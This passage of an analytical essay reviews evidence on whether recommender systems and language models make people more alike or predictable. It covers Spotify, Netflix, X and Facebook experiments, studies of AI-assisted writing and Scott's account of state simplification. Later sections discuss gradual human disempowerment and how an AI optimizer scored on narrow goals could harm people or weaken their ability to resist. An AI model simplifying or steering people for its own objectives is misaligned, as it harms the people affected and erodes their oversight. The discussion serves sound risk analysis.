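Barlacchi and colleagues also report that each person's choices became less diverse over the two years, no matter how often people followed recommendations. This happened even when they never followed them, so the recommenders can't be the whole explanation. Without recommendations, the simulated people still choose mainly from popular items and their own past favorites, which may be enough to produce the decline.

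The measure, the Gini coefficient, is also a poor guide to predictability. It shows how unevenly a person divides her purchases among the items she buys. Someone who buys only coffee scores zero, and so does someone who buys 20 different items once each, although the entropy of their purchases is 0 bits for the first and 4.3 bits for the second.

### Evidence from Spotify and Netflix

Experiments on real platforms don't show people generally becoming more alike. In Holtz and colleagues' Spotify podcast experiment, personalized recommendations made individual listeners' podcasts less varied but made listeners differ more from one another. Among people who streamed podcasts from the home screen, where the recommendations appeared, the variety of those streams, measured by entropy, was 17.7 percent lower with personalization. Among people who streamed from other parts of the app, it was 3.3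 percent lower, so the recommendations may have had a small influence on what people looked for on their own. Differences between listeners grew by 14 percent on the home screen and didn't clearly change elsewhere.

Because the recommendations never updated during those two weeks, the experiment can't test the feedback loop. Longer records exist but are harder to interpret. Holtz and colleagues cite a study by Anderson and colleagues of ordinary Spotify use, in which the music people chose for themselves was more varied than the music they heard through algorithms. People whose listening became more varied over time had moved away from algorithmic recommendations. This fits the idea that recommenders narrow what each person listens to, though people who were already growing more curious might have started searching for themselves. Listeners with varied habits were less likely to leave Spotify,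 which could give the company a reason to protect variety.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, examined what happens as a recommender gets better. All of them worked at Netflix. Their experiment covered about 8.6 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the existing recommender, while the other received every improvement that Netflix's engineers released during that time. To measure concentration, the researchers squared each title's share of all plays and added up the results:

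HHI = Σ s(j)²

This sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, equals the chance that two randomly drawn plays are of the same title. With millions of subscribers, two random plays almost always come from different people, so the index is a reasonable measure of how alike people's viewing is. The index was 1.2 percent lower with the improved recommender, and the recommendations were 5.7 percent less concentrated. Viewing shifted from the most popular 5 percent of titles toward moderately popular ones, and the least popular half of the catalog gained almost nothing.

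Aridor and colleagues explain this by noting that a recommender with little data about a title tends to recommend hits instead. A better recommender needs fewer viewings to predict who would enjoy a lesser-known film, so it can recommend different films to different people. This gives the skeptics' argument about better prediction some support from a real platform, at least on whether people become more alike.

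The experiment is much weaker evidence of how predictable each person is. Subscribers with the improved recommender played 1.2 percent more distinct titles, which could mean slightly more variety, but they also played 0.62 percent more in total. The index could also fall if each subscriber settled into a narrower niche of her own. And since both groups had used Netflix's recommendations before the experiment began, the experiment can't show whether years of recommendations had already made them more alike.

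### Many writers and a few language models

A language model can make people more alike without learning anything about them. Suppose 100 people each need a name for a café. Working alone, they might come up with 80 different names. If they all ask the same model and take its first suggestion, they may end up with only ten different names, and each person may still prefer the model's suggestion to the name she would have thought of.

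AI output tends to be less varied than human output. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combined five sets of ideas and found the AI-generated ones less diverse than the human ones in every set, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. But it notes that most such studies compare AI working alone with people working alone. People who use AI can ignore its suggestions or rewrite them.

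Fewer experiments have measured how diverse the work is when people and AI produce it together. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six results from four studies with 1,017 participants. Work that people produced with AI was 0.86 standard deviations less diverse (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33), which is a large difference. Six results are too few to show which tasks or ways of working are responsible.

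Dong and Yakura (2026) addressed that question with a larger experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class. One group wrote alone. A second group first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, adapt or ignore. A third group had to think of their own metaphor and then received suggestions only for the sentence explaining it.

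The researchers used software to turn each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar each list was to the average of the lists for the other metaphors on the same topic. Higher scores mean that people's metaphors were more alike.

| How people wrote | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| With AI's ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
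| With AI's help explaining their own ideas | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI's ideas made the metaphors more alike among both native and non-native speakers. Without AI, the non-native speakers, who had 34 first languages among them, wrote more varied metaphors than the native speakers. With AI's ideas, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in variety between the two groups. People who got AI's help only with their explanations kept their own ideas but expressed them more uniformly. Their metaphors alone were not detectably more alike than those of people without AI, but their metaphors and explanations together were more alike.

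Something similar may be happening outside experiments. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that language models made writing simpler and more uniform while preserving its main content. It also cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote more similar argumentative essays when they used a model trained to follow instructions. That experiment comes closer to measuring opinions, but someone may use a model's argument in an essay without believing it. Other experiments test whether AI changes what people believe.

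People can recover some of the lost variety when they have a reason to. In two trials for *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write a sales pitch for a camera. Half could use an AI assistant however they liked. Independently, half could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality.

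Most people who had the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with someone waking up. People then edited the drafts or asked for changes, and the finished pieces were much more varied, though by most measures still less varied than those written without AI. Among people who used AI, the bonus for originality led to more diverse writing, but the effect was statistically significant only in the larger trial, and their writing remained less diverse than that of people working without AI. Jo and Raghavan also found that people with more experience of AI relied on its text more and wrote more similar pieces, so practice with these tools may not make people's writing more varied.

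At least one experiment found the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people who saw many AI-generated ideas submitted a more diverse set of ideas than a control group did. The effect size was 0.31 when people knew that the ideas came from AI and 0.26 when they didn't. The first figure means that a random pair of ideas from the AI group would differ more than a random pair from the control group about 66 percent of the time. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect. AI suggestions may make people's ideas more diverse when they include things the group would have missed, and less diverse when everyone adopts the same few suggestions.

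Nearly all of these results concern similarity between people. Dong and Yakura collected one metaphor per person on each topic, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had become more repetitive. A columnist who starts using AI might write more like other columnists but become harder to predict from her own past work, because she now covers subjects she wouldn't have thought of herself. Researchers would need to follow the same writers for months, with and without AI, to find out whether this happens.

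### People who adapt to the system that judges them

Recommenders and language models can make people more alike even when they behave naturally. People can also deliberately change their behavior because they know a system is monitoring them. A job applicant who thinks software will screen her application may add the words she expects it to scan for. If thousands of others do the same, their applications become more alike, although their skills haven't changed.

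In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adapt to recommenders in this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657 of them. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each one. The songs came in random order and didn't depend on anything the participants did, so only their beliefs about the system differed.

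The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the public's taste. Before the second session, they also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The remaining third got no such information.

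People who thought likes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. Those who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3 more within the first five seconds and clicked more often on the player's other controls. They also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues interpret this as people trying to train the algorithm, giving up some enjoyment at the time to get better songs later.

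Some participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but this is unlikely to explain everything. People who thought listening time mattered gave 3 fewer ratings than people given no information, although their instructions didn't mention ratings.

The participants gave the algorithm more explicit signals in the form it seemed to use. This made them easier for the algorithm to interpret, but not necessarily more predictable or more alike. Listening times varied less among people who expected recommendations, partly because they spent less time on each song, which left less room for variation. The researchers didn't measure whether participants behaved more like one another.

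Adapting to a recommender can make people look less alike. Cen and colleagues cite a model by Haupt and colleagues in which users exaggerate how much they differ from other types of user. Suppose a woman likes jazz and pop equally but worries that the app will take her for a typical pop fan and stop finding her unusual jazz. She might then play jazz 90 percent of the time. The entropy of her choices between the two would fall from 1 bit to 0.47, making her easier to predict, but her record would look less like those of most other users. People tend to converge when they adapt to a single standard, as the job applicants do, but they may exaggerate their differences when they adapt to a system that sorts them into types.

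Others try to be harder to predict. In a survey after the experiment, about 47 percent of participants described adapting to algorithms in everyday life, according to ChatGPT's classification of their answers. Some used private browsing or kept several accounts. One said they tried to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube by liking videos they disliked and leaving the room while those videos played. These tactics add noise to the system's data, but they also take time that people might have spent watching what they like.

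### Institutions that come to need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole institutions rather than particular tools. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, whose votes and purchases may carry less influence. This could happen through many ordinary decisions to use whatever works best, without any AI seeking power.

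A company that tests its products on simulated customers could, in a small way, make people more alike without meaning to. Dong and Yakura gave three language models the backgrounds of the human writers in their study and asked the models to write metaphors as those people. Every simulated set was less diverse than every human set, and the best model reached only 75 percent of the diversity of people writing without AI. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5, so newer ones may do better. But a company that relied on such simulations would design for a narrower range of tastes than the public really has. People with unusual needs would find fewer products that suited them and might have to settle for the standard ones.

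One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would have capable AI too. Loyal assistants could warn voters and shareholders that they are losing influence and help them organize while they still have enough power to act. How much this helps depends on whether people would give up the short-term benefits. A shareholder whose assistant warns her about automation may still want the company to automate if its rivals do.

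Dependence on people hasn't always protected variety. Factories kept workers to a schedule because they needed their labor, and a factory that no longer needs workers has no reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger as a warning that people will lose influence than as a prediction that they will become simpler.

### Whether the developer is the optimizer

One objection to this whole view is that a company is itself an optimizer if it tests many versions of its recommender and keeps the most engaging ones. This holds even if each piece of its software is myopic and the recommender has no incentive to make people alike.

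Suppose a video company tests 200 changes in a year. Half of them narrow what people watch and half broaden it. If 60 of the narrowing changes and 40 of the broadening ones raise engagement, and the company keeps those 100, it has made 20 more narrowing changes than broadening ones.

The same process can also make people less alike. Netflix's engineers tested each change separately and mainly sought to increase engagement. Aridor and colleagues report that viewing became less concentrated, even though the engineers designed none of the changes to favor titles by popularity. Selecting for engagement can therefore make people more or less alike, depending on which changes happen to hold their attention.

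The objection is stronger when a company selects for low variance. Suppose an electricity company tries two versions of its thermostat program and keeps the one with steadier demand. If demand is steadier because residents have given up on changing their thermostats, the company has kept the version that led them to give up.

However widely we draw the boundary, we can ask whether making people more alike helped a version get chosen. If the company would have kept the same version even if it had left people as varied as before, the sameness was a side effect. By this test, the thermostat company is an optimizer that gains from predictable people. Chaney and colleagues' simulation is different because nobody in it chose among recommenders by their results.

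Writing assistants are a harder case. Dong and Yakura had 351 people rate the metaphors without knowing which writers had used AI. Native speakers who had seen AI's ideas got higher ratings for originality and for how well their metaphors fitted. Non-native speakers who had seen them got higher ratings only for fit. Writers who want good ratings therefore each have a reason to take AI's ideas, and their writing becomes more alike as a side effect, although they gain nothing from sounding like everyone else.

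But the assistant's developer also makes choices that affect variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* cites research in which training models to follow instructions made their vocabulary more varied but their sentence structures and meanings less varied. If developers reward answers that most people rate highly, and most people prefer familiar answers, then training rewards sameness directly, rather than only producing it as a side effect. Sameness is still a side effect if raters simply like clear answers and those answers happen to resemble each other.

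The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. When sameness is a side effect, a developer may be able to reduce it without giving up much, for example by adjusting training data to account for the influence of earlier recommendations, or by asking writers for their own ideas before offering suggestions. But if sameness raises the score a company selects for, such changes will lower that score, and the next round of tests may give the company a reason to undo them.

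## What happened when states simplified the people they governed

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and from products that are only a few years old. Governments have been simplifying their subjects' lives for centuries, and their record can help show whether imposed simplicity eventually defeats whoever imposes it, which the four views dispute. If it does, a capable AI would have a selfish reason to leave people as they are, but it would need some other reason if the damage fell only on the people.

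The best-known account is James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Some of the most harmful schemes it describes gave rulers much of what they wanted, so its cases only partly support the lesson many readers have taken from it, that planners who override local ways of life wreck their own plans.

### Why states wanted surnames and standard measures

Early modern rulers knew very little about the people they taxed. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a 2010 discussion of his work, Scott explained that officials who guessed wrong either demanded so much that people fled or revolted, or collected less than they could have.

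Taxing grain was hard when people disagreed on how to measure it. In eighteenth-century France, a pint was 0.93 liters in Paris and 3.33 liters in Précy-sous-Thil. Villagers argued over how high to hold the grain while pouring it into a basket, since a longer fall packed it more tightly, and whether to level off the top. This confusion hampered the king's officials, but lords could use it against their peasants by lending grain in small baskets and demanding repayment in large ones. The historian Witold Kula estimated that the bushel used to collect the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. When the French drew up lists of grievances just before the Revolution, many complained about measures.

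Officials had similar trouble with names. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had only a given name, and neighbors added a trade or a father's name when they needed to tell two Johns apart. In 1427 Florence tried to record the wealth, land and members of every household. A third of households in the city gave a second name, but only a tenth did in the countryside, and the project failed largely because people were slow to cooperate. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines assigned each town a few pages from an alphabetical catalog of surnames, so whole towns ended up with names that began with the same letter. Officials and priests had to reject any document that used a different name, and teachers had to stop their pupils from using one.

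The state had changed people's names to fit its list, so it was no longer just describing them. People may also change on their own when they know what officials are counting. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an inspector could count from the street. The count was a good guide to a house's size until peasants began building houses with fewer openings. Scott wrote that the effects on the peasants' health lasted for more than a century.

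Uniformity also saves administrators money. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) quotes Scott's comparison between city plans and prison uniforms. It is less trouble for a prison if every prisoner wears the same color and size, and for a planning office if every block is alike, because each exception takes staff time. Ashby's law applies here too, since an office can respond in only a few ways.

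### German forests

In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue the princes' forests could produce each year. They defined five sizes of tree and estimated the timber in each with the geometry of cones. They then counted the trees of each size in a sample plot and used growth rates to work out how much they could cut without running out. Their tables left out anything that earned the prince nothing, such as leaves for fodder, bark for medicine and branches for fence posts.

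Foresters then replanted the forest to match the tables, with Norway spruce or Scotch pine of the same age in straight rows. Work crews could follow a few simple rules, and merchants could buy uniform logs. For nearly a century, this gave steady yields at low cost, and German forestry became the standard for the rest of the world.

The decline came with later plantings. The first spruces had grown in soil the old forest had built up. The new forest had little undergrowth or dead wood, so it supported fewer of the insects, birds and mammals that help renew the soil. Pests spread easily among trees of one species, and the trees knocked each other over in storms. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who reported that the first generation grew excellently but production fell by 20 to 30 percent after two or three generations of pure spruce. Owners then spent heavily on fertilizer and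 pesticides and tried to bring back the missing animals.

Villagers lost the use of the old forest long before its owners lost any money. It is less clear whether the owners lost overall. In a 1999 review of Scott's *Seeing Like a State* in the London Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright complained that Scott never says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. A 30 percent fall in timber production doesn't settle the question, because the planted forest may have started out producing far more than the natural one.

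### Soviet collectivization

Soviet planners were much more ambitious. At the end of the 1920s, most peasants still decided what to plant and how much to sell. The government wanted cheap grain for its cities and export, and it saw the villages as a political threat. Village farming was also hard for an outsider to follow. In one Russian village, Novoselok, a household might work ten to fifteen separate strips of land, so that every family had some of each kind of soil. Villagers moved the boundaries as families grew or shrank.

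Stalin's government forced peasants onto large collective farms. Officials could then set crops and quotas for one farm instead of hundreds of households, and the law tied members to the farm. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, which left the new farms short of horses for plowing.

According to official Soviet figures, the state collected about 11 million tons of grain in 1928 and nearly 23 million in 1931, although the 1931 harvest was smaller. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932 and 1933 range from about five million to nine million. Scott thought that new archival evidence had, if anything, lent credibility to the high estimates of deaths from collectivization as a whole, which are around 10 million.

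The collective farms lasted for nearly sixty years. They were inefficient throughout, and by the 1970s the country was importing grain on a large scale. But they gave the state what Scott called "appropriation and political control". It could choose the crops, fix rural wages and take a large share of the harvest, and the peasants had lost most of their power to oppose it.

Scott blames the poor farming mainly on planners who ignored what peasants knew. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued instead that collectivization failed because of bad incentives. If he was right, workers would have had little reason to work hard even if the planners had known everything about every field.

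### Villages in Tanzania and a capital in Brazil

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, had kinder aims than Stalin. He argued that the government couldn't provide schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors to families scattered across the countryside. Between 1973 and 1976, the state moved about five million people into new villages. Officials drove families there in trucks, and in some places they destroyed the old houses so nobody could go back. Nyerere also accepted that the state might sometimes have to make farmers grow a certain crop until they saw that it paid.

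According to Scott, whom DeLong quotes, officials often chose sites near roads, where the soil was poor or unsuitable for the crops people knew. Farmers now lived too far from their fields to guard them against pests. Crowding encouraged cholera and livestock diseases, and herders who had to keep their cattle around one village ruined the pasture. Tanzania had to import large amounts of food in 1974 and 1975, but there was also a drought, so it's hard to say how much of the shortage the new villages caused.

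The state gained less control than it wanted. Some people ran away, and others smuggled their crops, traded unofficially or worked as slowly as they could. Scott believed that this resistance, together with the state's weakness, made the program less destructive than it might have been.

Some of the rules in such schemes served no practical purpose. During a similar campaign in Ethiopia, one farmer had to move his large, well-built house about twenty feet to line it up with the others in its row. Scott blamed this on a belief that whatever looks orderly from above must work well.

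Brasília, which Brazil built as its new capital, is a milder example. Its architects put homes, offices and shops in separate districts and made the apartment blocks almost identical. The design got rid of traffic jams but also of busy street corners. Residents invented the word *brasilite* for how the place made them feel. Twenty years after construction, the planned city was only about half full, while almost a million people lived in the unplanned suburbs around it.

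### The knowledge that planners missed

The planners overlooked metis, the local know-how that comes from long experience. A ship's captain may know navigation theory thoroughly, but he lets a local pilot steer into harbor because the pilot knows how the sandbars shift and what the currents do at night. Metis is tied to a place, so a pilot who moved to another port would have to learn much of it again.

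Tanzanian farmers had this kind of knowledge. They grew many crops together in fields that looked chaotic to visiting experts. Tall plants shaded shorter ones and broke the force of the rain, which kept the soil from washing away. Some crops ripened during the hungry months before the main harvest, and others survived drought, so a family was unlikely to lose everything at once. Experts who looked only at one crop's yield in a good year missed most of these advantages. Farmers who moved to unfamiliar land lost some of the benefit of this knowledge, even if officials let them plant as they pleased.

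Organizations rely on metis even when it isn't in their rules. Workers who want to put pressure on an employer sometimes follow every rule exactly, and production slows because the rules leave out much of what they normally do. A controller who wants people to follow a script therefore depends on them to deviate from it when necessary.

### Two verdicts on each scheme

Judging these schemes by what they did for the people gives different answers from judging them by what they did for the ruler.

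| Scheme | Effect on the people | Effect on the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| German forestry | Villagers lost fodder, medicine and other goods | Steady revenue for nearly a century, then lower yields and higher costs |
| Soviet collectivization | Millions died, and farming stayed inefficient | More grain for the state and lasting control of the countryside |
| Tanzanian villages | Poorer land, more disease and long walks to the fields | People were easier to reach, but many evaded the rules |
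| Brasília | Less traffic but dull streets | A working capital, though most people settled outside the plan |

Collectivization is the clearest evidence that a state can impose simplicity without defeating its own aims. It was one of the worst disasters of the century for the people involved, but the government stayed in power and got its grain. The forest owners eventually suffered from their mistake, but the men who planted the first spruces were dead by then. Tanzania was the only case in which people's resistance quickly deprived the state of much of what it wanted.

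The political theorist Jacob Levy argued in a letter to Cato Unbound that while Friedrich Hayek stressed how much planners can't know, the planners Scott describes change society until they can know it. Levy thinks they often succeed in learning much of what they need to run things. A government that wants to collect grain doesn't have to understand how Novoselok divided its land into strips if it can abolish the strips.

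A ruler's own system can still mislead him. *AI as Social Technology* describes how provincial officials in Mao's China exaggerated their harvests. The central government took crops on the basis of those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The statistics were easy to read because every province reported in the same form, but they were wrong. The Communist Party stayed in power after the famine, so we shouldn't assume that a large enough error will remove whoever made it.

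### Four conditions for disaster

Scott didn't think that surnames and maps lead to famine by themselves. In his account, the worst disasters happened when four conditions came together:

- The state was trying to make nature and society orderly enough to administer.
- Its leaders held what he calls a high-modernist ideology, meaning great confidence that experts can redesign society from scratch on scientific principles.
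- It was authoritarian and had the power to force the plan on people.
- Civil society, such as independent associations, newspapers and churches, was too weak to resist.

A wheat farm in Montana suggests why the last two matter. American and Soviet agricultural experts admired each other's work and shared a faith in giant mechanized farms. In 1918 Thomas Campbell founded one on 95,000 acres, much of it leased from Native American tribes, with $2 million that the financier J. P. Morgan helped him raise. Campbell said farming was 90 percent engineering, and he chose flat land and undemanding crops to prove it. Drought hit the farm in its second year, and the government ended its price support in the third. Morgan lost $1 million. The farm struggled on until Campbell died in 1966, but it never showed that it was more efficient than a family farm.

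Campbell had much the same idea as the Soviet planners, but he couldn't force anyone to work for him or seize his neighbors' wheat. Scott says that large companies simplify the world at least as eagerly as states do, but that companies need the simplification to be profitable. The comparison shows that an equally grand plan can fail without killing anyone, but it doesn't prove that coercion caused the Soviet disaster, because the two farming systems differed in many other ways too.

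### What Scott's critics say

Seabright began his review with the story of Aimé and Véronique Guibert, who had never made wine but bought land in southern France in the early 1970s and followed the advice of two professors. Critics compared their first vintage, in 1978, to Château Lafite. Seabright found that nobody he told this story to expected it to end well, because people like stories in which experience beats textbook knowledge. He thought Scott had the same bias and had distorted his argument to make a better story, much as planners had distorted cities to make them look better.

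Seabright also distinguished two meanings of failure. A scheme may achieve less than its supporters hoped, as nearly everything does, or it may leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. Soviet collectivization failed in the second sense. Modern scientific agriculture has caused serious environmental problems, but he thought it absurd to list it alongside collectivization. Similarly, traditional healers made some real discoveries, but modern hygiene and public health have cut infant deaths enormously, even in poor countries.

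The Green Revolution strengthens this objection. In the second half of the twentieth century, new high-yield crops and artificial fertilizer saved millions of people from starvation. Scientists developed standard solutions and spread them across whole continents, which sounds much like high modernism. One possible reply is that farmers could try the new seeds on part of their land and see the results at the next harvest. A planner who spreads something that already works takes a much smaller risk than one who orders a whole country to adopt something untested. But Japan's rulers remade almost every institution at once after 1868, and the country prospered, so gradual change isn't always necessary.

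Many people also want simpler lives. A farmer whose children will go hungry if he misjudges the weather has impressive metis, but he may well hope that they get government jobs. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo report in *Poor Economics* that most poor people who run tiny businesses would prefer a regular salary. A salaried worker has a more predictable life than a street trader, and may feel freer too. We therefore can't assume that every loss of variety in people's lives is a harm, or that an AI offering them regularity would have to use force.

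Scott accepted that legibility has benefits, since a state can't vaccinate people or help them after a flood without knowing where they are. The economist Donald Boudreaux added in Cato Unbound that strangers can lend him money because they can use his Social Security number to check whether he pays his debts. DeLong gave an example from the sixth century, when the emperor Justinian discovered that great landowners were hiring away his soldiers to use as private thugs. Justinian couldn't see what was happening on their estates, so their tenants had no protection. Another participant, Timothy Lee, replied that coercion set the schemes Scott described apart. The internet is highly standardized too, but most of its users joined because they wanted to.

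Useful records can become dangerous when someone else takes control of them. The Dutch state kept accurate population records for other purposes, but they showed who was Jewish and where they lived. This is one reason so few Dutch Jews survived the German occupation.

The political scientist David Laitin called Scott's evidence selective, since a writer with all of history to choose from can always find examples that fit. DeLong asks why Scott opened with German forestry rather than with the English farmers who, a century or so earlier, had worked out by experiment which crop rotations were sustainable. Suppose 100 schemes in history met all four of Scott's conditions, and some of them ended in mass death. A writer who studied only those disasters would find the four conditions every time, whether there were five disasters or 95. So we can't learn from Scott's cases how often simplification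 ends in disaster, or whether it does more harm than good on average.

These cases can disprove claims that something never happens. Collectivization shows that a controller can benefit from simplifying people in a way that ruins their lives. The German forests show that a simplification can look like a success for nearly a century before its main harm appears.

### Would an AI meet the same conditions?

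An AI would differ most from these states in needing less administrative order. Officials merged fields and renamed people partly because clerks couldn't keep track of so many exceptions. Software could record every strip of land in Novoselok, update the boundaries whenever the villagers moved them and still work out each family's tax. This is Farrell and Fourcade's point about narrow categories, applied to farming. But the Soviet government also wanted grain that the peasants didn't want to give up. With better records, it would have known where they had hidden the grain, so it might have taken more while leaving their strips in place.

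An AI also needn't share the planners' overconfidence or their preference for straight lines. It could try a new kind of village in three places before moving five million people. It might learn some metis by watching thousands of farmers over many seasons and comparing their methods with their harvests. It is uncertain how well this would work in unusual conditions. *AI as Social Technology* warns that a model may give no sign that a situation is unlike its training data, whereas a harbor pilot knows when he is in an unfamiliar port. The largest models are also so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals, so they may be slow to reflect changes in local conditions.

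Foresight may not help if the planner doesn't care about what it foresees. Suppose trees take 80 years to grow, and a mixed forest yields timber worth 100 at every harvest. Spruce yields 110 the first time and 75 every time after that. A planner who discounts the future by 2 percent a year values each harvest at about 0.205 times the one before it. Measured at the date of the first harvest, the totals are:

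Mixed forest: 100 + 100 × (0.205 + 0.205² + …) ≈ 126

Spruce: 110 + 75 × (0.205 + 0.205² + …) ≈ 129

The planner would choose spruce while knowing exactly what would happen to the soil. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the totals are about 182 and 172, so the planner would keep the mixed forest. A more capable AI would predict the later harvests more accurately, but its discount rate would come from its designers or its training.

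Neither total includes the villagers' fodder and medicine. The foresters knew that people got these from the forest, but left them out because such uses earned the prince nothing. An AI scored on timber would have the same reason to ignore them. Adding them to the score would mean deciding how much timber a village's medicine is worth. Farrell and Shalizi argue that optimization can't settle trade-offs between things with no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the US Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and no calculation could determine which mattered more.

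For the same reason, an AI's ability to correct errors quickly may not protect people, because an error is a gap between the system's goal and its results. In 1931 the Soviet state collected twice as much grain as it had three years earlier, so an AI scored on grain collected would have found little to correct. If its score had included the next ten harvests, it might have left the peasants more seed and animals. It would have spared the peasants from hunger for their own sake only if its score had counted hunger.

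Mao's government was acting on exaggerated harvest figures. An AI with satellite images of the fields could have caught the exaggeration within weeks, but one that depended on written reports might do worse. Farrell and Shalizi expect that officials whose careers depend on an AI's assessments would try to influence what it reads, as Chinese officials have already done with economic statistics.

An AI could make a government's orders harder to escape. In Tanzania, the state's weakness limited the damage. Plans also often change as they pass through officials who misunderstand them, quietly soften them or take bribes. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote that a chief executive's commands lose something at every level of a company, but that AI agents told to jump will ask "how high?" Such obedience would be useful when the command is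 sensible, but under a leader like Nyerere or Stalin it would remove one of the few things that helped the people being moved.

This leaves civil society, which informs rulers and restrains them. Rosa Luxemburg, a revolutionary who criticized Lenin from the left, warned that without elections and a free press, public life would fall asleep and nobody could correct the leaders' mistakes. An AI with good sensors might not need newspapers to learn that a harvest had failed. But people would still need newspapers, courts and unions to make it change its goal, and these have often had power because rulers and employers depended on the people in them. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right that AI will reduce this dependence, a strike that would once have stopped a railway may barely disrupt it. Civil society could therefore be weak even in a country that has never banned it.

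Resistance also depends on people noticing what is happening to them. Tanzanian farmers knew who was moving them and could run away at night. People who welcome a long series of small changes may never have an obvious occasion to object to them as a whole.

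## What experiments on platforms and AI assistants show about changed preferences

People who read a feed every evening may change in many small steps without noticing, because they can't compare themselves with who they would have been otherwise. Experiments can make a similar comparison by randomly assigning different feeds to similar people, and researchers have published several large experiments of this kind since 2023. Other experiments have tested what happens when an AI assistant learns from its users' approval.

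These experiments bear on four claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| What a system shows people changes them | People who get a different version at random come to want or believe different things |
| The change lasts | The difference remains after everyone returns to the same version |
| People become easier to predict | A forecaster that isn't part of the system makes fewer errors about them |
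| The system learned to cause the change | The change is larger when training rewards the system for its later effects |

A study can strongly support the first claim without bearing on the last. Newspapers, for example, change their readers' opinions, but a printing press has no mechanism for learning from those changes.

### Taking the algorithm away

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less incivility. But the new feed did not significantly change how polarized they were on the issues, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about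 politics.

During the same election, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). They lowered the ranking of posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics. The share of like-minded content fell to 36.2 percent, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. None of the eight attitudes they measured changed detectably. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move an average person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile, but not smaller ones.

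People also engaged with the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before. Their taste for such posts had apparently not faded, although the posts they still saw after the ranking change may have been the most appealing.

Both experiments began with people who already used Facebook or Instagram. If the algorithm had changed their opinions years earlier, and those opinions didn't change back within three months, the researchers would not have detected the change.

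### Turning it on

In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned people to one or the other. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 40.9 percent of those who switched lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4 percent of those who kept the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these opinions. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility toward the other party.

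Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists after people stop using the algorithmic feed because they keep following the accounts they found through it. Users who received that feed began to follow more conservative activists. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to the algorithmic one.

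That is a plausible way for a change to last, but the experiment compared two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand, rather than turning the algorithm on and later off for the same people. The researchers acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to the same posts, perhaps because they care more about control.

The effect on X was about as large as the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook. The two experiments measured different attitudes, but their results conflict less than they seem to.

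### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Other researchers kept the algorithmic feed and altered its contents. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered X's feed as people opened it. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. The extension moved high-scoring posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

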